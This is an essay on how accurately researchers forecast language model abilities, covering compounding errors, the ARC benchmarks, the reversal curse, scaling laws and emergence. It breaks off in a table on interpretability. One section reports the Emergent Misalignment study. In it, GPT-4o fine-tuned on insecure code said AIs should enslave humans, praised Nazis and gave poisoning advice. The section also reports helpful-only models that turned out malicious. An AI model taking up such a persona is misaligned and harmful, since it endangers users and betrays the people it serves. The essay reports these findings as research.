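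Some text probably does explain LeCun's example, since school physics books discuss friction between an object and the surface under it. Even if none did, his conclusion wouldn't follow. In many stories, someone carries a tray and arrives with the cups still on it, or tips the tray and the cups fall. A network that must predict thousands of such passages will do better if it represents the rule that things travel with whatever supports them, even if no sentence states that rule.

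How much ordinary physics a network can learn from text depends as much on the text as on the network. Few people could match LeCun's expertise in networks, but it gave him no special knowledge of what billions of pages contain.

His later statements are broader. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) will not lead to human-level AI. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he saw the approach as essentially a dead end and favoured "world models", systems that learn from images, video and other data to predict the results of their actions. Neither statement includes a test or a date, which makes them harder to score.

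### Small errors multiplied

LeCun also had an argument against the way language models produce answers of any kind. They are autoregressive. As *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains, the model applies the same fixed function at every step to the text so far. In talks from 2023, LeCun supposed that each step has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n steps is then right with probability

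P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and n is 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or one chance in 23,000. Even a model that gets 99% of its steps right would almost never complete a long piece of reasoning. Some people doubted for similar reasons that language models could do research mathematics.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, that nothing corrects them, and that e stays the same. Relaxing any one of these assumptions changes the answer greatly.

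| Assumption about answers of 1,000 steps | Share that are right |
|---|---|
| Every step has a 1% chance of error, independently, with no correction | 0.004% |
| The average error rate is still 1%, but most errors fall in a tenth of the answers | 81% |
| The model notices and repairs 99% of its errors | 90% |
| The error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 37% |

For the second row, suppose a model makes an error at 0.01% of steps in nine subjects out of ten and at 9.91% of steps in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it nearly always fails on the tenth subject and usually succeeds on the others. Real errors do cluster like this. An early chatbot writing about a chess game might report that a queen had been captured when it hadn't, and then comment on a position that didn't exist. For a given average rate, the more the errors bunch together, the more answers contain none, so this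 clustering doesn't support LeCun's argument, even though one error leads to more. LeCun himself called independence a very strong assumption in a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

The objection that a next-word predictor cannot correct its mistakes is more serious. Finished prose rarely includes a mistake followed by its correction, so a model trained only on such prose has few examples of recovery to learn from. Reinforcement learning provides them, because the model makes its own mistakes during training. It earns the reward only if its final answer is right, so the algorithm strengthens habits such as checking a result and going back. Where a program can check the finished answer, the model can also try again. If one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 99% of the time.

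The error rate also varies from step to step and from model to model. The word "hand" is easy to predict after "on the other", and most of the risk in an answer comes from a few real decisions. LeCun's formula also sets no fixed limit on length. If e is the error rate per step, a model has an even chance of success at a length of about 0.69/e, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles that length. The formula would produce the seven-month doubling in the complexity of software tasks that AI agents can complete if e halved every seven months, so someone could also use it to forecast rapid progress.

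Mathematical proof is a hard test of the argument, because one invalid step can ruin a proof. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

### Chollet's puzzles

In 2022, Fridman asked LeCun about an intelligence test by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, and LeCun replied that it was not really relevant in the short term. The test has since become one of the most closely watched in the field. Chollet published it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. An unstated rule, such as "fill in every enclosed area", turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle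 has a different rule, so memorising answers helps little.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt retrieves the program that fits it best, and the model runs that program on the input. He calls this "memorize, fetch, apply". In his view, such a model can reach any level of skill at any task with enough training data, but it can't combine old programs into a new one when a task is unfamiliar. He concluded that larger models of the same kind would keep failing his test.

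Language models did badly on Chollet's puzzles for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although programs that simply tried out large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, at about $26 a puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, at an estimated $4,560 a puzzle. Chollet's team had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

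Chollet publicly changed his mind on the day of the announcement. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He could have held back, because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* points out that Chollet had wanted a solver to need little test-specific training and little computation.

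But he revised his view only of o3, not of older models. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judges which are promising, and that this lets it build new programs, which earlier models could not do. "Architecture is everything", he wrote, though he admitted that his account of o3 was speculation. However, Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that o3's predecessor o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from more of that training. If so, the training had changed much more than the architecture.

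Chollet correctly expected o3 to score below 30% on his forthcoming second test, ARC-AGI-2. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored in single figures. AI systems have since done well on that test too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in the annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. Entries must run offline on limited hardware, so these scores did not depend on spending thousands of dollars on each puzzle.

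The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions that takes compared with a person. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores on the hidden games as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that kept its earlier reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

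Much of this rise came from changes to the software around the network. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting it keep its past reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program and check the program against what happened in the game. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights, so the July scores were a very poor measure of what the network could do.

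### From "it only does this" to "it cannot do that"

People made this kind of argument before computers existed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered her in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. One version of her objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and he attributed the objection to the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. He added that philosophers and mathematicians were particularly prone to this mistake.

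Experts on language models are in the same position. They know in far more detail than most people how a model learns by predicting text. But the consequences of training a network on trillions of words are very hard to derive, and nobody had derived them when Bender and Koller wrote about sums or when LeCun wrote about tables.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner named a related mistake the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Someone commits it by describing a system in low-level terms, such as "it only does statistics" or "it only predicts the next token", and concluding that it can't have some higher-level ability. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is only hammers hitting strings. *against llm reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists conclusions that people wrongly draw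 from the phrase "just pattern matching", including that models rely purely on rote memory and never infer abstract rules.

"Predicts the next token" is an especially weak basis for concluding that a model cannot do something, because it describes the training task and the form of the output but leaves open what the model computes to choose each token. A model can output, one token at a time, any answer that a person can type. Knowledge of the training method has supported narrower predictions, for instance that models will do worse on rare versions of familiar tasks, but these are about where a model will be weak rather than what it can never do.

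The inference is valid when a proof connects the mechanism to the limit, and some such proofs exist. One example concerns whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps uses the same number of layers however long the string is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that such a network, if it stores its numbers with fixed precision, can do no more than a circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s that the number of gates these circuits need to answer the odd-or-even question grows exponentially with the length of the string. So beyond some length, the transformer must get some strings wrong, however it is trained.

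The model can get around this limit by writing out its steps. For the string 1011 it writes "odd, odd, even, odd", one word for each digit, and the last word is the answer. Each word is easy to choose because it depends only on the previous word and the next digit. The network has the same number of layers as before, but it runs once for every digit, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the string. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth, given enough written steps, can compute anything that a circuit of corresponding size can.

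A model that writes out its steps is still predicting one token at a time. The theorem therefore limits how much a transformer can do before it gives its first word, but doesn't place the same limit on next-word predictors in general. Somebody who applied the theorem to a model that could write out its reasoning would have made a false prediction, even though the theorem is true. A forecaster would also want to know how long a string must be before a particular model fails, and the theorem doesn't give that length.

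### Were the sceptics talking about a different kind of system?

Defenders of these arguments can reasonably reply that the systems that passed the tests were mostly not pure next-word predictors. Developers had trained them with reinforcement learning and given them many attempts at the same problem, tools for running code, and files for keeping notes. The sceptics may have been right about language models on their own and wrong only about the products that companies later built.

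Chollet was largely right about "scaling up" the kind of model that existed when he wrote. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model without training in reasoning, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, far below o3. Prediction itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, though. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch to predict the tokens of the puzzles, including the solved examples from the puzzles it would face, and it scored 44% on the public set. But this model adjusts its weights to the new puzzles before answering, and Chollet had named such training as another way to get around the limit.

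Marcus also limits his claim to large language models. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he describes himself as "at least modestly bullish" on artificial general intelligence but doubts that these models are the way to get there.

The reply works less well for the others. Bender and Koller did restrict their claim to models trained only to predict text, but GPT-3 was such a model, and it could add three and five. LeCun's table example was about any machine trained only on text, however powerful, so it also covers models trained on text in better ways. LeCun accepted on Twitter in 2023 that training could make e smaller, but thought that a real solution to compounding errors would require models that were not autoregressive. The developers of reasoning models reduced the problem with models that still write one token after another.

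To forecast what AI products will do, even a sceptic who was right about pure language models must also assume that nobody will soon add what is missing. Whether someone will depends on how much money and effort companies put into the problem, and on whether a fix already exists. Knowing how the current model works doesn't settle either question, and may distract from both.

For years Chollet had recommended combining neural networks with a search through possible programs. In his post on o3, he listed two ways the model fell short of this. Its "programs" were reasoning in ordinary language, so it could not run them and check the results, and he believed it depended on examples of reasoning written by people.

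The first point has held up well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an open language model, that writes and tests programs for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The second point looked doubtful within weeks. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, with no human-written examples of reasoning in that stage of its training.

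## Predicting a model's behaviour before testing it

Forecasts that a language model will never do something have often been wrong. Forecasts that it will do worse on one task than another, for a stated reason, have been much more accurate, although both kinds often start from the fact that the model learned by predicting text. Researchers have also predicted a large model's results from those of smaller ones, and guessed the results of experiments they had not seen. These methods need different kinds of knowledge, and some have worked much better than others.

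### Improbable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode the message, you count back the same number of places. Anyone who can undo a shift of one or three can also undo a shift of two.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They told it the shift and gave it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two.

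McCoy and colleagues had expected a gap of this kind. They borrowed a method from biology, where a species' way of life helps to predict its abilities. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has a better memory for places than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. The equivalent for a language model is predicting internet text, so it should do better at tasks that have many examples in that text. People who write about ciphers online mostly shift letters by one place, which is the simplest example; three, which Julius Caesar used; or thirteen, which forums use to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three shifts and below 3% on the other 22.

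They also predicted that a model would make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how common such an answer is in ordinary writing. Only one sentence fits a coded message, so for a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every other sentence, and the second makes no difference. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to sentences that almost fit.

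One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, while ordinary English favours "own" at that point by 10,000 to 1. Together they favour "own" by 500 to 1, and GPT-4 wrote "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained on this problem should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that the network actually does it.

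To test the prediction, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to produce strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When each letter was shifted thirteen places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it did very poorly at decoding a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

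The same pattern appeared in other tasks.

| Task | GPT-4 on the common version | GPT-4 on the rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Join letters from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Put reversed words back in order | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Shuffled sentence: 53% |

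The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it is very common online, while the second has no particular use. Sorting numbers also provides a good control for the alphabetical sorting task. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but "ascending" and "descending" order come up about equally often. The theory therefore predicts almost no gap when the model sorts numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

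The theory did not predict every result correctly. A shift of thirteen is by far the most common in that sample, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected the models to struggle, so we can't infer from their results how often ordinary users would run into the problem.

This is still one of the best examples of someone predicting what a model will do from knowledge of how it learns. That knowledge was quite basic. The argument requires the training task, a little probability theory, and a good idea of what people write on the internet, but no detail about attention or layers, so a linguist could make it as well as an engineer could.

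McCoy and colleagues make claims of the form "X is harder than Y" and explicitly reject claims of the form "LLMs can't do X". A better prompt that let GPT-4 decode a shift of two would refute the second kind of claim but not the first. However, the first kind is much less informative. Someone who accepted the whole argument could have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse with a shift of two than with a shift of three, but not that it would score 2%.

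A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) put the theory to a harder test in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, which studied o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks. It joined second letters correctly 99.9% of the time. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning before it gave an improbable answer.

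For sorting, o1 did very well in both alphabetical and reverse order, so the gap between them disappeared. It came back when the task was made harder by using lists in which every word began with "i". So the prediction about which cases are harder still held after a large change in training, though the weakness mattered less in practice. It should matter even less for a model that can run code, since a few lines of code can decode any shift cipher perfectly.

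### Reversed facts and counted letters

Two other weaknesses became popular examples of how next-word prediction affects a model. The first is the reversal curse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. When given a celebrity, GPT-4 could name the parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually couldn't answer who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

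Famous people's names appear far more often than their parents' names, which might have explained the gap. So Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts, each stated in one direction only. When they asked about these facts in reverse, the models gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

The training method makes this easy to understand. When a network is trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the algorithm makes the second name more likely after the first, but nothing in that step makes the first more likely after the second. This explanation came after the result, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than the cipher predictions were.

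The reversal curse affects facts that a model recalls from its weights. A model can easily reverse a fact stated in its context, so a chatbot can avoid the problem by searching the web. Developers can also reduce it by training on some text in reverse order. The claim that language models cannot learn "B is A" from "A is B" would therefore have been a poor forecast of what chatbots can do, though it describes a real feature of ordinary pre-training.

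The other example is counting letters. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is that the network receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. This sounds like something only an insider would know.

Tokenization is at best part of the explanation for GPT-4's errors in counting letters. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a spelling test of 1,000 words that each form a single token, and it spelled 99.9% of them correctly. It had information about the letters but was bad at counting them. Given a string of 30 letters, it answered 30. Given a string of 29, it also answered 30, a number that people write much more often. Across lists of up to 100 items, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is in web text than with how large the number is.

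Reasoning models can write a word out letter by letter and keep a tally, so the strawberry question is now easy for them. Related weaknesses lasted longer. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed counting the objects in an image among the simple tasks that leading systems struggled with.

### Forecasting a large model from small ones

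A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on training a model wants a numerical prediction of its performance, not just a prediction that it will do worse on some tasks than on others. Scaling laws are formulas that provide such numbers by relating a model's performance, usually measured by its loss, to the resources used to train it.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. Researchers average the loss over text that the model did not see in training.

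Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes at OpenAI and found that loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the amount of computation used efficiently in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The next tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.89 again. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which anyone can extend with a ruler.

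According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a similar curve to predict GPT-4's final loss. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and included an extra constant for the loss that no amount of computation removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

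Loss means little to a user, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would pass tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It described its prediction for one group as very accurate and those for four others as almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

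Experts made these remarkable forecasts mostly by extrapolating trends. Kaplan and colleagues found the power law by measuring models, without knowing what the models computed internally. An outsider with OpenAI's measurements could have fitted the same curve. Engineering knowledge was important before the curve was fitted, because the line is straight only if the small and large models are trained in comparable ways.

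Even specialists could misread the trend. Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. For about two years, companies had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

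OpenAI's report also describes a trend that straight-line extrapolation would have got wrong. "Hindsight neglect" is a set of questions about whether taking a bet was the right decision. For example, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $900 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. Taking the bet was still the wrong decision, because it loses about $810 on average. The prompt first shows solved examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can wrongly learn to judge a bet by its result.

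Larger models had done worse on these questions than smaller ones, and the task had won a prize in a competition to find such tasks. GPT-4 then got nearly all of the questions right. Perhaps mid-sized models could pick up the misleading pattern, while GPT-4 could also work out what the question asked. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already reported similar reversals. When larger models were tested on the competition's eleven winning tasks, performance on six of them fell with size and then rose again.

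### Sudden abilities

A model's loss can be predictable even when its abilities are not, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million depends on multiplying three-digit numbers. If a model learned to predict those tokens perfectly, and its loss on them fell from 7 to 0, its average loss would fall by only 0.000007. That drop would be too small to see on a graph of average loss, but anyone who used the model for arithmetic would notice the improvement.

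In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models scored close to chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and wrote that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If that is right, extrapolation fails for the abilities people most want to be warned about.

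Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Many tests give a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ, the same formula that underlies LeCun's argument about compounding errors. A steady rise in p can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score.

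| Accuracy on each token | Share of ten-token answers that are entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column could rise smoothly over several generations of models while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps mostly became gradual improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

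Much of the apparent mystery therefore came from the scoring. But all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. And the smooth curve helps a forecaster only if someone has measured the right quantity in small models and knows how it relates to success. This is especially hard for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that a model's score on these tests depends on how much probability it puts on each wrong answer, and that this is difficult to extrapolate.

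Rescoring does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that, even with smooth scores, models stayed at chance on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain level.

Fine-tuning offers a partial remedy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Researchers can measure how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and fit an "emergence law" that estimates when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed this method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* and could in some cases predict abilities in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This range is far smaller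 than the ten-thousandfold gap across which OpenAI predicted loss.

All these forecasts concern pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from what developers do afterwards, including further training and letting models use more computation on each answer. Even a forecaster with exactly the right scaling law for pre-training would have missed much of the progress made by reasoning models.

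### A result that surprised the researchers

Neither method helps much in predicting the side effects of a new kind of training. Forecasters must rely mostly on intuition, and the best-known recent test of that intuition began by accident.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user wasn't told about. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. It also began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should enslave humans. It also praised Nazis and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.

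According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model gave clearly misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

The researchers who found emergent misalignment had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. They asked the model to rate the security of its code, and it gave itself 15 out of 100. It then gave itself 40 for alignment with human values, which made them wonder if something was wrong. Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking for a napalm recipe, but the model refused. The strange answers appeared only when they tried harmless questions. *finding emergent misalignment*, an account by one of the researchers, attributes the discovery to luck: "there were at least a few separate necessary steps".

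Before publishing, the group surveyed other researchers. Owain Evans, who led the project, said when announcing the paper that participants saw a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he calls the survey "little" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect.

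Mixing the real results with invented ones was a good idea, because people who know what happened tend to think they would have expected it. But the survey collected judgements of surprise rather than probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score. The group also ran the survey because one result had already surprised them. The survey therefore shows that expert knowledge was not enough to foresee this result, but not that experts are usually wrong about experiments. It also didn't include lay people, who might have been just as surprised, or might have found it natural that a machine taught to cheat people would become malicious.

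Someone who knew how fine-tuning works could have made either of two predictions about this experiment. Networks can learn very specific habits, and 6,000 examples are very few compared with the pre-training data, so it was reasonable to expect a model that wrote bad code and was otherwise normal. But one can also think of a chatbot as a character that the model plays, based on the people described in its training data. Someone who quietly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably not a nice person in other respects, so on this view the model might behave badly elsewhere too. Evans suggests that a generally malicious assistant may fit the data more easily than one that is malicious only when writing Python. This idea of the model playing a character predates the experiment, and people who held it could fairly say that the result fits their view, though it would be stronger evidence if they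 had written the prediction down beforehand.

Control experiments support the second way of thinking. GPT-4o showed no misalignment when the group trained it on secure code, and little when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code for the class was just as flawed as in the original experiment, but writing it no longer suggested bad character.

Even after discovering emergent misalignment, researchers have had trouble predicting when it will occur. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed no misalignment unless asked for code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code, and found the effect in all nine models it tested, at rates of up to 40%. Yet Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), as summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a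 Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found it consistently in only 2 of 12 models with openly available weights.

Some details that look trivial matter, such as the length of the responses in the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the improvement disappeared when the responses were made similar in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that the reason for the broad effect is still unsettled, because each rival explanation rests on different models and data.

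Developers can also miss the effect in their own models. Evans describes models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could test how dangerous they might be. The models turned out to be somewhat malicious, which Anthropic had not intended. Its staff knew exactly how they had trained the models, but were using them for internal work before noticing the malice.

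### Choosing the better research idea

Emergent misalignment is a single result, and it became famous because it was surprising. A fairer test of intuition would use many ordinary experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks.

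Twenty-five researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs in all. The researchers typically spent nine minutes on a pair, and about two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. The majority vote of the five experts on each topic was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The best expert on each topic did better, at 60.0% overall. Wen and colleagues treat this as a ceiling for human performance, but they chose the best experts using the same answers, which inflates the score. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, so the 60.0% gives no reason to think that any of these experts had real skill at the task.

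However, the majority got 22 of only 45 pairs right, and a panel whose true accuracy was 60% would do that badly or worse roughly one time in twelve. Both methods in each pair had also appeared in a published paper, which excludes most ideas that an expert could easily tell were hopeless. The experiment suggests that experts have little ability to choose between two respectable methods from a short description, but it didn't test whether they can reject bad ones.

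Wen and colleagues also built a system for the task by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and letting it search older papers. The system got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right, seven more pairs than the experts did. That difference could partly be luck, but the system also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which is too high to be explained by luck.

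Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got about 52%, and other leading models were also close to chance, even though they had presumably read a great deal about how neural networks work. The improvement came from feedback on thousands of past comparisons, far more than a human researcher ever gets. The fine-tuned system still scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen before.

The experts seem to have been swayed by complicated mathematics. When the more mathematically complicated method in a pair was the worse one, they often picked it, while the system did not. Technical detail made their judgements less reliable here, because impressive mathematics looks like a reason to expect good results, but only to people who can follow it.

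Language models without special training also do badly on a broader version of this task. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six of them whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. None was right more than 52.6% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57.0%. GPT-5.4 was right about whether an advance would happen in time only 49.1% of the time, although it picked the approach behind an advance from four options 79.2% of the time.

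Models do better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight AI research problems to 24 human experts and 20 models. They designed experiments, which a separate AI agent ran, and used the results to decide what to try next. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the computation, though the margin of error is wide. Feedback was quick, so good first guesses mattered less than they would in a project where each experiment takes months.

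People may be better than AI models at knowing when to trust their guesses. Scale Labs asked experts in physics, biology and chemistry to predict the results of recent experiments in their fields. The experts were right about 20% of the time, no better than the leading models. But they were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable, and about 5% of the time on questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident the models were. Wen and colleagues asked their experts for a choice and a reason but not a probability, so we don't know whether AI researchers can also tell their good guesses from their bad ones.

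## Whether looking inside a model improves predictions

Bender, LeCun and Chollet knew how language models learn, but they could not see what the trained networks were computing. Perhaps someone who could see the computation would make better predictions. This is easiest to test with a model so simple that all its workings fit on a screen. Researchers can show the workings to some people, hide them from others, and compare the two groups' predictions.

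### Seeing the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a statistical model. The simplest version started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers randomly chose who saw these numbers and who saw only the model's predictions. Other participants had a version with eight features, again with or without its numbers. All versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

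In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, because they could calculate them. People who saw all eight numbers did worst, even worse than those who saw no numbers.

The experiments also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, with no adjustment for how odd this combination is. Participants who had seen the model's numbers stayed closer to its inflated price than those who hadn't.

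| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the numbers make people correct the large error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
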